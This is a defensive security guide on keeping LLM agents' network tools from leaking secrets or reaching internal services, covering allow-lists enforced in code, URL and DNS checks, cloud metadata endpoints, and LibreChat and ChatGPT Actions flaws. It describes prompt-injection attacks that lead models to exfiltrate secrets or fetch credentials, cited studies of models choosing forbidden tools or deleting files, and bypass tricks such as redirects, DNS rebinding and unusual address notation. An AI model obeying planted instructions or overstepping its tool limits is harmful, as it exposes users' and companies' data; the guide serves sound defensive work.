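The bottom row shows the difference between changing what a model tries to do and restricting what its tool can do. With the allow-list in place, the model still tried to send the request in all thirty runs, but the software blocked it every time.

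Lan and colleagues tested three other filters outside the model. Nothing got past those either, but the results are harder to interpret. One filter blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", which the attack's address contained. The other two looked for secrets in the outgoing URL. The model apparently made far fewer attempts with these two on, although a filter that runs after the model writes its request shouldn't affect what it writes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious values when monitoring was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the monitoring.

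The 88% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to larger models. Lan and colleagues say they designed the test to favour the attacker, with the secret in plain view, a minimal system prompt and an explicit format for tool calls. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested none, and the results for Opus 5 suggest the opposite. The prompt measures might also work better on a model that follows them more closely.

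The allow-list result does carry over, because the software enforces the list without any input from the model. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list, so the test confirms that the code worked but gives little evidence about an attacker who sends data through a permitted site. They mention that an attacker could do this through compromised legitimate domains or open redirects (pages on a trusted site that forward visitors anywhere). One of the four domains on their list was also named as an internal host. Such a list can stop a secret from reaching a stranger's server but still let the tool call an internal service, which is the flaw in TicketOracle.

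### Where the check belongs

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend an identifier-only tool and a network that blocks everything not explicitly allowed, but they tested neither measure. Their two versions of TicketOracle differed only in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that a particular check in code would have worked. Their argument for these measures is good, and the allow-list row in *Silent Egress* supports it.

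Enforcement should not rely on any language model, including a second one that reviews tool calls. Such a reviewer may catch many attacks, but if it reads text that the attacker influenced, its verdict also depends on that text. Asking the user to approve every request is weak for a different reason, because, as Lan and colleagues point out, most people can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is genuine.

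*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), another single-author preprint, compared rules written in the prompt with rules enforced outside the model, using an allow-list of tools instead of URLs. Three models each received 200 tasks that pushed them towards a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics assistant to issue a refund. When the prompt named the permitted tools and forbade all others, Llama 3.1 8B chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37.0%. When a proxy between the models and the tools enforced the allow-list, the figure was zero for all three.

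The result was zero because the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list the models saw. The other figures probably exaggerate the problem, at least for Haiku, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate test, the models could decline, and no permitted tool could satisfy any of the 100 requests. Haiku, restricted only by the prompt, made no tool call in 99% of cases.

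The proxy checks each call again when it arrives. This second check enforces the boundary, because a web page can contain the name of a tool that was hidden from the model, and the model may then try to call it. Hiding a tool mainly makes the model less likely to try calling it.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant that can run commands on a developer's machine. The program enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt or in a project's guidance file influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows.

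The documentation also shows how a rule outside the model can fail. One example tries to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses by matching the text of the command. The pattern no longer matches if the model puts an option before the URL or writes `https` instead of `http`. If the rule grants permission, the program just asks the user about the command, but if the rule forbids something, the rewritten command can get past it. Anthropic also warns that restricting the page-fetching tool does not prevent network access if the model can still run `curl`. The list has to cover every route to the network, which is one reason to enforce it in the network as well as in the tool.

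The prompt is still useful. Listing the allowed operations there reduces wasted calls to others, and TicketOracle's prompt did stop the direct attacks. A developer can put the list in both the prompt and the software, and rely only on the software to enforce it. The software can also log the calls it refuses. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

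A check outside the model still cannot judge whether a permitted action is a good idea. Leong built a monitor that let an assistant delete files only with a signed token naming the permitted area. Across 1,350 trials, it allowed no deletion outside that area and stopped 83 attempts. Of these, 34 used symbolic links (file-system shortcuts) to disguise the real location and would have passed a simple comparison of path names. Leong describes this as a test that the checks work correctly and makes no claim about attackers who adapt to them. In a separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor, one exposed a flaw in the code, which Leong then patched.

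However, when an assistant already held a valid token, it deleted files inside the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials. These deletions broke none of the monitor's rules. The shop assistant would have the same weakness if it had a `cancel_order` operation. A planted product review could lead it to cancel the customer's own order, and the call would pass the checks on the tool, host, order number and ownership.

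David C passes on a rule of thumb, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After the assistant has read a stranger's review, the software would refuse to cancel anything for the rest of that conversation, because the stranger could not have cancelled the order.

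## Checking where a URL leads

A URL can match a name on the allow-list and still lead to a forbidden machine, because the name may resolve to an internal IP address or the reply may redirect the client elsewhere. The software therefore has to check where each connection goes as well as the URL itself.

### Four things a check can examine

Suppose the shop lets its assistant read a courier's tracking pages through a tool that accepts URLs from the model. The allow-list permits `https://track.courier.example` on the default port, 443.

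The simplest check examines the text of the URL, for instance by testing whether it begins with the approved entry. This is unsafe because a longer host name can begin with the same characters and belong to somebody else. The owner of `courier.example` controls host names that end in `.courier.example`, but not longer names that only start with `courier.example`. The general URL syntax also allows a user name before the host, so the approved name can appear in a URL that leads to a different host. Some of LangChain's web crawlers made prefix errors of this kind.

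A better check parses the URL and compares its host with the allow-list. This works only if the check and the program that sends the request identify the same host. Two URL libraries may split an unusual URL differently, so the check may approve one host while the client connects to another. OWASP also warns about Unicode and other character transformations during input validation. Some clients convert unusual characters in a host name into ordinary letters before looking it up, so a check that runs before the conversion examines a different name from the one the client uses.

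Even when a URL's hostname is parsed correctly, the check also needs to examine the address that the name resolves to, because the domain's owner can point it to a private or loopback address. The check then has to ensure that the client connects to the address it examined, because the client may look up the name again and get a different answer.

| What the check examines | Value in the example | What it can miss |
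|---|---|---|
| Text of the URL | Begins with `https://track.courier.example` | A longer host name with the same beginning |
| Parsed host | `track.courier.example` | A name that resolves to an internal address |
| Resolved address | 203.0.113.25 | A different answer when the client looks up the name again |
| Address connected to | 203.0.113.25 | Misuse of the approved service itself |

The address check is useful even for a short list of exact hosts whose owners, like the courier, have no reason to attack the shop. Domains change hands, attackers take over DNS accounts, and administrators publish internal addresses by mistake. For a short list, the check is a second line of defence. A tool that may open any public web page relies mainly on the address check, because it has no list of approved names.

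### A procedure for each request

OWASP's prevention advice briefly covers most of the necessary checks. OWASP recommends allow-listing schemes, ports and destinations, disabling HTTP redirects, and guarding against DNS rebinding, in which a host name's address changes between the check and the connection. The software can do the following for each URL.

1. Parse the URL once and build the request from the resulting parts. Refuse a URL that the parser rejects or that contains a user name or password. This prevents the check and the client from finding different hosts in the same text.
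2. Compare the scheme, host and port with the allow-list, and require an exact match on all three. Convert the host to lower case and fill in the default port first. This keeps out similar-looking hosts, unexpected protocols and other services on the same machine.
3. Look up the host name and collect every address in the answer. This prevents the client from using an address that nobody checked.
4. Convert each address to its numerical value, extract any IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address, and refuse the request if any address is not public. This prevents a permitted name from leading to an internal service, whatever notation the address uses.
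5. Connect to one of the checked addresses without another lookup. This prevents DNS rebinding.
6. Turn off automatic redirects in the client. This prevents it from requesting a new URL before the software has checked it.
7. If the reply is a redirect, refuse it or return to step 1 with the new URL, up to a fixed number of redirects. This prevents an approved site from forwarding the request to a forbidden machine, and the limit prevents endless loops.

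In step 2, the software should also check the request against the policy's rules about methods, paths and parameters, and it should repeat this check after a redirect. If the new URL has a different host, the software should also remove any credentials meant for the old host.

Fixing the URL scheme keeps the tool away from local files and also helps protect internal services. Adobe gives the example of an attacker who forces a server to send a command to an internal Redis database or load a file from an internal file host.

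Filling in the default port avoids needless refusals like those in LangChain's APIChain. Converting host names to lower case also helps avoid them, since host names are case-insensitive.

The software compares the host name with the list (step 2) before the DNS lookup (step 3) so that it never looks up unapproved names. A lookup can itself send information out, because the query may travel to a DNS server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker's page leads the model to put a secret into a host name, the lookup can deliver the secret even when the software later refuses the connection.

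OWASP also advises against sending raw responses to clients. The shop's order-status tool could extract the status from the reply and discard the rest. If a request reached the wrong machine despite the other checks, the tool would then return an error to the model rather than the contents of an internal page.

### One address, several notations

Step 4 requires numerical values because the same address can be written in several ways. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four numbers separated by dots, but some networking libraries also accept it as a single number. A check for text beginning with `10.` would miss a private address written that way, although the operating system would still connect to it.

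IPv6, the newer address format, uses 128 bits, usually written as groups of hexadecimal digits separated by colons. Part of the IPv6 range is set aside for IPv4-mapped addresses, which embed IPv4 addresses so that software written for IPv6 can also handle IPv4 destinations. The museum's address, 203.0.113.10, can be written in this format as `::ffff:203.0.113.10` or `::ffff:cb00:710a`. Both are the same 128-bit number, and on most systems connecting to either reaches the museum's ordinary IPv4 address. Other IPv6 formats also embed IPv4 addresses, including one for networks that translate between IPv6 and IPv4.

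Rules for address ranges usually give the first address and the number of leading bits that must match. For example, `10.0.0.0/8` covers every address whose first eight bits match those of 10.0.0.0. A program that has converted an address to a number can compare those bits directly, regardless of how the address was written.

n8n's *SSRF protection* describes this kind of check in a workflow-automation product. With the protection enabled, n8n blocks private, loopback and link-local ranges by default, including IPv6 ranges, and it checks DNS results and redirect targets as well as the original URL. IANA's registers list further special-purpose blocks. A maintained library function that accepts only public addresses is therefore usually safer than a list of forbidden ranges that each developer copies by hand.

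### DNS rebinding

The owner of a host name can change its address at any time. Each DNS answer includes a lifetime, which is how long other systems may reuse it. Operators often choose a short lifetime so that they can quickly move visitors away from a failing machine, but an attacker can use one to make two lookups, moments apart, return different addresses.

Suppose a tool may open any public page and the model requests one on `pages.example`. The checking function looks up the name, gets 203.0.113.40 and approves the request. The application then passes the original URL to its HTTP client, which looks up the name again. This time it gets 10.0.0.5, so the client connects to a machine inside the private network, at an address the function never checked.

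Programmers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Checking immediately before the request shortens the gap but doesn't close it, and checking twice doesn't close it either. The reliable fix is to connect to the address that passed the check. If requests go through a proxy, the proxy often looks up the name itself, in which case it has to check the address too.

Requiring `https` gives some protection against rebinding because, unlike plain `http`, it makes the server present a certificate valid for `pages.example` before the client sends the path or any credentials. An internal service will not normally have one, so the connection fails. But the client has by then already contacted the internal machine, and the timing or the error may reveal that a service is listening there.

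UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth*, a security vendor's page, objects that a client that connects to a stored address loses the host name it needs for the certificate check. This happens if the developer replaces the host in the URL with the IP address. Many HTTP libraries instead let the developer supply the lookup or connection function, so the client can connect to the checked address and still verify the certificate against the original name. Turning off certificate checks to make the connection work would give up the protection that `https` provides.

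The defence the page describes accepts any host that resolves to a public IP address, so it is closer to a deny-list of internal addresses. The page gives rebinding as a reason allow-lists alone fail, but with a list of exact host names, an attacker would first need to control an approved host's DNS records, which is much harder than registering a new domain.

### Three URLs traced

The shop's list now has a second courier host, `returns.courier.example`, also for `https` on port 443. The model's first request is for `https://track.courier.example/parcels/5501`. The scheme, host and port match the list, and the lookup returns only 203.0.113.25, which again stands in for a real public address. The software connects to that address, verifies the certificate for `track.courier.example` and receives an ordinary page. It accepts the request and passes the tracking details to the model.

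The next request is for `https://returns.courier.example/labels/88`. It also matches the list, but the lookup returns 10.0.0.5. The courier's staff have mistakenly published the address of a machine on their own private network. On the shop's network, 10.0.0.5 is the payroll database. The software refuses the request at step 4, and the shop can tell the courier about the error. Even though there was no attacker, the software would have sent the request to the payroll database if it had checked only the host name.

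The third URL, `https://parcels-abroad.example/5502`, comes from a redirect. The model's original URL, `https://track.courier.example/parcels/5502`, passed every check, but the courier's server redirected the client to a partner that delivers abroad. The software starts again at step 1 with the new URL and refuses it at step 2 because the partner is not on the list, so it never looks up the partner's address. It would have refused a redirect to a loopback address at the same step.

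### How LibreChat repaired its checks

LibreChat, an open-source chat application that works with models from several companies, fixed one of these checks but missed the next. Its Actions feature turns an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of an API, into tools for a model. The user who configures the agent supplies the specification, which includes the API's address. Unless LibreChat restricts the destinations, that user can choose where its server sends requests.

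CVELogic's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025) describes an early form of the problem. A user with access to LibreChat's Actions could supply a crafted specification and have the model use it to reach URLs that only the server could access. LibreChat patched this in version 0.8.1-rc2, but researchers at SBA Research in Vienna found that the same version still had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in its default configuration.

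According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US vulnerability database, LibreChat's Actions feature did not restrict which services an agent could contact by default. Agents could therefore reach internal components such as the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) API, which LibreChat's default installation sets up alongside the main application. RAG finds relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The default setup lacked the most basic check, which is to compare the destination with a policy.

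NVD lists 0.8.1-rc2 as both the vulnerable version and the fixed one, which cannot be right. SBA Research's *SBA Security Advisory* lists the fixed version as 0.8.2-rc2, which is also the number of the release that NVD links to. An administrator who relied on NVD's description alone could have kept running the vulnerable version.

The fix in 0.8.2-rc2 added a check on host names. OSV's *CVE-2026-31945* (March 2026) reports that the new code did not test whether a name resolved to a private address, so a harmless-looking name could pass the check and lead to an internal service. The flaw affected both Actions and connections to MCP servers, and it remained through version 0.8.2.

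Version 0.8.3-rc1 fixed this. LibreChat's release notes list "TOCTOU-Safe SSRF Protection for Actions and MCP", presumably the same fix. That wording suggests that the developers also dealt with DNS rebinding. With a lookup before the request alone, an attacker could still have changed the address before the client's own lookup.

The function that recognised private addresses failed to detect IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses in hexadecimal form, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31943* (2026). A user could reach private, loopback or link-local addresses that the function would have blocked in ordinary notation. The flaw remained in both 0.8.3 release candidates, so administrators who installed 0.8.3-rc1 for the DNS fix were still exposed to it. Version 0.8.3 added detection of the hexadecimal form, and LibreChat's release notes list the change under domain validation.

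OSV rates the notation flaw 8.5 out of 10 and the DNS flaw 7.7. The scores differ because OSV lists a low impact on data integrity for the notation flaw and none for the DNS flaw. That distinction is hard to justify because a request might change data in either case. Both flaws let a user reach internal services, and NVD notes that Actions supports various HTTP methods. An administrator should probably not treat the DNS flaw as less urgent.

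These repairs covered Actions and MCP, but LibreChat had other ways to send requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-54033* (June 2026) concerns a setting that lets users enter the base URL of their own model service. Before version 0.8.4-rc1, LibreChat did not check that URL for private addresses, restrict its scheme or tie the connection to a checked address. The developers had apparently not applied their existing protection to this setting. Requiring every feature to fetch URLs through a single function makes such omissions less likely.

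LibreChat uses a deny-list by default. According to LibreChat's *Actions Object Structure*, if an administrator sets no `allowedDomains` list, LibreChat blocks internal targets and allows all external domains. The blocked targets include private and link-local addresses and common names for internal services, such as `redis` and `postgres`. If the administrator sets a list, Actions can contact only the domains on it.

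Such a list should have stopped most attempts to exploit the DNS and notation flaws, because neither an unfamiliar host name nor an internal address in an unusual notation would have matched an entry. An attacker would have needed an approved name that resolved to an internal machine. SBA Research therefore recommends using a non-empty list as well as installing the update.

SBA Research also recommends specifying the protocol and port in every entry. An entry containing only a domain permits every protocol and port on that host. Three of the four entries in the documentation's first example have this form, so an administrator who copies it and changes only the names will permit more protocols and ports than most tools need.

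### What the checks cost

Listing IP addresses instead of domain names to avoid DNS problems tends to fail because legitimate services change their addresses when they add machines, switch hosting companies or route around a fault. A content delivery network may also serve many customers from the same address, so approving one customer's address could approve unrelated websites too.

The procedure above avoids this by keeping a checked address for only one connection. Each new connection starts with a fresh lookup, so the courier can move its service without asking the shop to update its list. This usually adds little delay, because the client would have had to look up the name anyway. If the first address doesn't respond, the client can try another from the same checked answer.

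The rule against non-public addresses blocks some legitimate services. The shop may run its order service on its private network, and many companies configure DNS to return private addresses to their own staff and servers. These services need explicit exceptions. LibreChat lets administrators add internal addresses to `allowedDomains`, but a safer exception also fixes the scheme and port. For an internal host name, the exception should also specify the expected address or a small range, so that a changed DNS record cannot give the tool access to the rest of the network.

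Redirects are harder to handle because websites use them for ordinary reasons, such as moving visitors from `http` to `https`, adding `www` to a host name or replacing an old page. Refusing all redirects would make many harmless requests fail, but if the client follows them automatically, one approved page can send it anywhere. If the approved site has an open redirect, an attacker can exploit this without controlling the site. Redirects also played a part in an SSRF flaw in ChatGPT's Actions feature, which is unrelated to LibreChat's.

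Refusing every redirect is usually the best choice for a named API operation. The developer knows the correct URL in advance, so a redirect probably means that the API has changed or something has gone wrong. The owner of the allow-list entry should investigate in either case.

A page-fetching tool needs more flexibility. It can follow redirects between approved hosts and return a clear error for any other destination. For the courier's foreign deliveries, the error would include `parcels-abroad.example`, and the shop could then decide whether to add that host to the allow-list. Unless it did, customers with parcels abroad would get no tracking details from the assistant.

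## Internal services and cloud metadata endpoints

The shop's server can reach many machines that its customers cannot, including the payroll database at 10.0.0.5. What an attacker gains from a misdirected request depends on what those machines return and whether they authenticate callers. On a cloud server, the most valuable target is often the metadata endpoint, a local address from which the server reads its configuration and temporary credentials.

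### What lies behind the boundary

Administrative interfaces let staff restart programs, change settings or create accounts. Some have no login and accept requests from any machine on the network. Databases more often require passwords, but caches and test copies may not. Some databases accept queries over HTTP, so a page-fetching tool can send them queries.

An assistant that searches company documents usually relies on a retrieval service, such as the RAG API that LibreChat's agents could reach by default. If the main application controls which documents each user can see, a request sent straight to the retrieval service bypasses that control. If the service also accepts new documents, an attacker can store text there that later enters other people's prompts.

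### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

Programs on cloud machines often need to use other cloud services, such as file storage. Developers used to give them access by copying a long-lived key onto each machine, where it could leak along with the code or a backup. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, a 2019 post from Amazon Web Services (AWS), presents the metadata service as the solution to that problem.

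The operator attaches a role, which is a named set of permissions, to the machine. A program on the machine sends an HTTP request to the link-local address 169.254.169.254 and receives temporary credentials for the role. The program includes these credentials in its requests to storage or other services, which check what the role may do. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure use the same address for their own metadata services.

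Anyone who steals the credentials can do whatever the role permits. In one of AWS's examples, the Get-pics role lets a program read one collection of photos and do nothing else, so a thief could copy the photos but not delete them. If a role can read every file the company stores, the thief can too, usually from their own computer.

The credentials expire, but expiry provides only limited protection. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so an attacker who can still exploit the flaw can fetch a fresh set. The sample token in Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* lasts 3,599 seconds, or about an hour, which is long enough to copy a lot of data.

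AWS warns customers about services that make HTTP calls on their behalf, and gives proxies, HTML and CSS validators, and some XML processors as examples. A page-fetching tool is also this kind of service.

### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder copied the data of more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. The FBI's criminal complaint against Paige Thompson, filed in a Seattle federal court that July, describes three commands. The first reached a server through a misconfigured firewall and obtained credentials for a role with "WAF" (web application firewall) in its name. The second used those credentials to list the bank's storage folders, and the third copied their contents. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

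On the usual reading, the first command went to the metadata service. According to the complaint, Capital One said the role did not normally list storage folders, yet it had permission to do so. If the role had had narrower permissions, the same firewall error would have exposed much less.

### Which forged requests each provider refuses

The first version of AWS's metadata service, IMDSv1, answers a plain GET request, so an attacker who controls only the URL that a server fetches can read the credentials for the server's AWS role. IMDSv1 is secure only if nobody can manipulate a program on the machine into requesting those credentials, though AWS called it "fully secure" when introducing its replacement. The security site BeyondMachines describes a March 2025 campaign that tried to get credentials from IMDSv1 through server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in websites hosted on AWS machines.

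Google Cloud and Azure require each metadata request to include a fixed header, a named line of information. Google Cloud denies any request without `Metadata-Flavor: Google`, which it explains as a sign that the caller meant to ask for metadata. Azure requires `Metadata: true`, according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*. Most page-fetching tools don't send either header, so a forged URL alone usually fails. But both headers are publicly documented, so they don't identify the caller.

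AWS's second version, IMDSv2, uses a session token instead. A program first sends a PUT request, an HTTP method that websites seldom use, and receives a secret token valid for up to six hours. It must then include the token in each GET request for metadata. An attacker who can set headers but send only GET requests cannot obtain a token. AWS reports that it found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set arbitrary headers, and that requiring both the PUT request and the token stops the vast majority of real SSRF flaws, but it gives no figures for either claim.

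The providers' documented rules lead to the following results for a request sent by a program on the machine itself.

| What the attacker controls | AWS, version 1 allowed | AWS, version 2 required | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL of a GET request | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| URL and headers of a GET request | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| URL, headers and method, with replies visible | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

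The bottom row matters for language models because some developers give a model a general HTTP tool that takes a method, headers and a URL and returns the reply. A model can use such a tool to complete the AWS session in two calls, just as a legitimate program would. Developers should set the method and headers in code, particularly for a tool that accepts URLs.

Other forged requests come from outside and pass through a misconfigured intermediary. Proxies often add a header called `X-Forwarded-For`, which records the original caller's address. Azure refuses requests that contain this header, and AWS won't issue a session token in response to them. Many web application firewalls don't add the header and pass on the caller's headers unchanged, so an attacker can send a fixed header through one. AWS relies on PUT to prevent this, because it found that most of these firewalls don't let PUT requests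 through.

AWS's hop limit keeps session tokens from leaking through a machine misconfigured as an open router or VPN. Every IP packet carries a counter. Each machine that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and the packet goes no further once the counter reaches zero. AWS sets the counter to 1 on the reply that contains the session token, so a program on the machine can receive the reply, but the machine can't forward it to an attacker elsewhere. The limit doesn't protect against a fetching tool that runs directly on the machine.

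### Settings that undo the protection

The version 2 protections depend on switching version 1 off. AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* states that machines accept both by default, and that AWS treats a request without the version 2 headers as a version 1 request. On a machine that accepts both, an attacker can skip the token.

Some machine images change this default. AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that machines started from the Amazon Linux 2023 image require version 2 and have a hop limit of 2 to support containers. A container packages a program with its own files and often its own network connection. Its traffic typically passes through the host machine, so a limit of 1 can stop it from getting a token. This is an advantage if the fetching tool runs in such a container and needs no cloud credentials.

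According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a setting chosen when a machine starts overrides both the account's default and the image's, so one old launch template can bring version 1 back. Changing the account's default also leaves existing machines unchanged. An organisation can write a policy that blocks any machine from starting without version 2. AWS also counts version 1 calls on each machine, so operators can find the programs that still depend on it before turning it off.

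Google Cloud lets a program request a token with fewer permissions than the role has. This is good practice for the program, but it doesn't restrict an attacker, who can leave the narrower permissions out of the request and get a token with everything the operator granted to the machine.

Microsoft warns that its Azure metadata service is "not a channel for sensitive data", because it is unauthenticated and open to every process on the machine. But the service also issues identity tokens, so exposing it is still risky. Azure has since added an optional feature, the Metadata Security Protocol. An agent on the machine intercepts each metadata request, identifies the program that sent it, checks the program against an allow-list and adds a signature, without which the metadata service refuses the request.

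By default, Microsoft leaves the metadata service open to all users of the machine, so the agent would also sign a request from a misdirected fetching tool. To prevent this, the operator has to write a narrower list. That list won't help if the fetching function runs inside the same program that legitimately needs credentials, because the agent can't distinguish the function's requests from the rest of the program's. Running the tool as a separate process under its own account is safer.

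Azure App Service, which runs web applications without the customer having to manage a whole machine, has a stronger check than a fixed header. According to *The Azure Metadata Protection You Didn’t Know Was There*, by the security vendor Tenable, the caller must know values held in the application's environment variables. An attacker can't look these up in the documentation, but a second flaw that reveals the variables would remove the protection.

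### The flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPT Actions

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures for a particular purpose, and its Actions feature connects it to outside APIs. In November 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, disclosed that he had used this feature to obtain an access token from Azure's metadata service. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly patched it.

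Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, explains how two protections failed in turn. Actions accepted only `https` URLs, but Azure's metadata service uses plain `http`, so Krut supplied an `https` URL on an outside server that redirected the request to the metadata address. OpenAI's server followed the redirect, but Azure refused the request because it lacked the `Metadata: true` header.

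Actions also let users authenticate to an API with a key and choose the name of the header that carried it. Krut gave this header the name and value that Azure requires. Azure then accepted the request and returned a token for its management API.

Azure's header requirement stopped Krut's first attempt, when he controlled only the destination, but failed once he could also set a header. A required header protects the metadata service only when the attacker can't set it. But a feature for connecting to arbitrary APIs almost has to let users set headers, because APIs expect their keys in different headers.

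OpenAI's software could have stopped the request by checking the redirect target, or by dropping the key when the redirect led to a different host.

The two accounts differ on how much the token exposed. Underhill writes that it gave access to sensitive cloud resources, while SecurityWeek writes only that Krut could have gained access to the underlying infrastructure. Neither reports that he used the token, so the role's permissions remain unclear.

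Underhill notes that a "Test" button on the configuration page sent the requests straight from OpenAI's infrastructure, so Krut didn't need to trick a model. A check that ran only on the model's tool calls would have missed these requests.

### From a fetched document to an internal address

In the ChatGPT case, the attacker configured the tool. If an application chains prompts, an attacker with no access to the application can attempt something similar through a document.

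Suppose the shop's buyers have an assistant that reads suppliers' documents and can open links in them. It runs on a cloud machine with a role attached. A buyer asks it to summarize a supplier's delivery terms, but someone has tampered with the document. The table shows how the attack proceeds, assuming every earlier control has failed.

| What happens | Control that would stop it here |
|---|---|
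| The tool fetches the document from the supplier's approved site | None, because this request is legitimate |
| The document's text enters the prompt and tells readers to open another address for the current terms | Withdrawing the tool for opening links once untrusted text is in the prompt |
| The model writes a tool call for that address | An allow-list of exact hosts, or a tool that accepts only document numbers |
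| The software looks up the host name and gets the metadata address | A check that refuses internal addresses |
| The server opens a connection | A network rule that blocks the tool from the metadata endpoint |
| The metadata service receives the request | A required header or session token that the tool doesn't send |
| The service returns credentials and the tool passes them to the model | Code that extracts only the expected fields from a reply |
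| The model writes a second tool call, which sends the credentials to the attacker's site | The same allow-list of hosts, applied to this call |
| The attacker uses the credentials from another computer | A role with few permissions |

The model might ignore the document's instruction, but the shop can't rely on that. The shop would not withdraw the link-opening tool after every document, since buyers want the assistant to follow ordinary links. The allow-list and the address check provide most of the protection, and the later controls matter when someone has made a mistake in one of those two.

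The number of chances to stop an attack depends on its aim. An attacker stealing credentials needs a second tool call to send them out of the network, and the attack can still fail there. But if the planted address belongs to an internal service that deletes records in response to a GET request, the damage is done as soon as the request arrives. Filtering the reply doesn't help, and neither does a narrow cloud role if the service never checks it, so the service itself has to authenticate the caller.

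### The order of the defences

The shop should start by removing the tool's route to the metadata endpoint. If no program on the machine needs cloud credentials, the operator can leave the machine without a role, so there will be no credentials to steal. AWS also lets operators turn off the metadata service for a machine, but warns that programs relying on it will stop working. If another program on the machine needs the service, a local firewall rule can allow that program and block the tool. Moving the tool to its own machine is often simpler and less error-prone.

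The next step is to block internal address ranges in both the tool's address check and the network. Metadata services can have addresses besides the well-known one. AWS also offers `fd00:ec2::254`, which operators have to enable, and Google Cloud uses `fd20:ce::254` on IPv6-only machines. Both are in IPv6's private range, so a rule that blocks only link-local addresses doesn't cover them.

Azure has another service, WireServer, at 168.63.129.16. This address is outside the private and link-local ranges, so a check that accepts every public address will let it through. By default, Microsoft restricts WireServer to administrators with firewall rules inside the machine. A tool that runs with administrator rights bypasses those rules, which is another reason to run it without them. The operator should block the address only for the tool, because the machine's system software may need it.

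Authentication protects internal services if a disallowed request reaches them. Each service should require a credential from every caller, including callers on the same machine. The tool must not attach this credential to every request automatically, or a misdirected request will carry it too. Adding authentication takes more work than adding a network rule, especially for old software, so it makes sense to start with services that can change data or hold customers' records.

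A cloud role with few permissions is the last defense, because it limits the damage only after somebody has stolen the credentials. It is still worth setting up on the first day, because doing so takes little work for a new tool. It also helps when credentials leak through a log or a stolen backup. Removing permissions from a role that several programs share is harder, because nobody may know which program uses which permission.

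### Permitting one internal API

The shop's assistant also needs to tell customers whether a product is in stock. The stock service runs on the private network at `stock.shop.internal` (10.0.4.20). The shop can give the tools access to much less than all of 10.0.0.0/8. Allowing the whole range would be the quickest change, but it would also let the tools reach the payroll database.

1. **Define an operation instead of permitting a URL.** The developers add `get_stock_level`, which takes only a product number and otherwise works like `get_order_status`.
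2. **Attach the exception to that operation.** Only `get_stock_level` may connect to 10.0.4.20. The page-fetching tool still refuses every private address, including this one, so a planted link to the stock service fails.
3. **Open one address and port in the network.** The firewall lets the tool's machine connect to 10.0.4.20 on port 443 and to nothing else on the private network. If the stock service moves, the requests fail until somebody updates the rule.
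4. **Give the operation its own credential.** The credential can read stock levels and do nothing more. The application adds it after the checks, so it never appears in the model's prompt, and the stock service refuses callers without it.

A network rule can't distinguish two functions on the same port. If staff also use port 443 on that machine to change prices, the assistant's credential has to be barred from changing them. If older software can't limit a credential in this way, the shop can put a small gateway in front of the service that accepts only the stock request, and set the firewall to let the assistant's machine reach only the gateway.

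Before release, the developers should test requests that should be blocked as well as the permitted call. From the tool's machine, they can try to connect to the payroll database, another port on 10.0.4.20 and the metadata endpoint. Each connection should fail. They should then call the stock service without the credential, and use the credential to try to change a price. If either request succeeds, the service is still relying on network restrictions to control access.

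## Crawlers and sitemap parsers

An assistant that answers questions about a website often uses pages that a crawler copied in advance, so it doesn't have to fetch them while the user waits. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, follows its links to other pages, and repeats the process on those. Other software stores the text in an index for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to explain the courier's delivery rules, so a crawler copies `https://help.courier.example/` every night. No model takes part in the crawl, so a check on the model's tool calls would miss every request the crawler sends. If a page on the help site links to an internal address and the crawler follows the link, the reply may go into the index and appear weeks later in an answer to a customer. LangChain warns in the source code of its sitemap loader that data could leak into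 other systems this way, even if the attacker doesn't get it at once.

### Why approving the first URL is not enough

The engineer who approves the courier's help site has probably read its start page and a few others. She has not seen the links that the courier's staff will add later or that an intruder might add. Ordinary pages also link to partners, social networks and payment services, which she has not approved.

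A sitemap is an XML file in which a website lists its pages for crawlers. Each entry contains a page's URL and sometimes the date of its last change. A large site can split the list over several files and publish a sitemap index, whose entries point to other sitemaps, called nested sitemaps, instead of pages. LangChain's *Sitemap* describes a loader that takes the URL of a sitemap, fetches all the pages in it and returns each page as a document. The loader also lets nested sitemaps point to further sitemaps. Whoever writes the sitemap therefore chooses which URLs the crawler requests, unless the crawler limits them.

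The scope of a crawl is the set of URLs it may fetch. "Only this site" is too vague to define it. LangChain's *Recursive URL* describes a setting that keeps a link-following crawler inside its root URL, while LangChain's *recursive url loader* describes the same setting as keeping the crawler on the same domain. The two descriptions differ when several sites share a host. In LangChain's example, Alice and Bob have sites under different paths on one host, and a malicious link on Alice's site can make the crawler send a request to Bob's.

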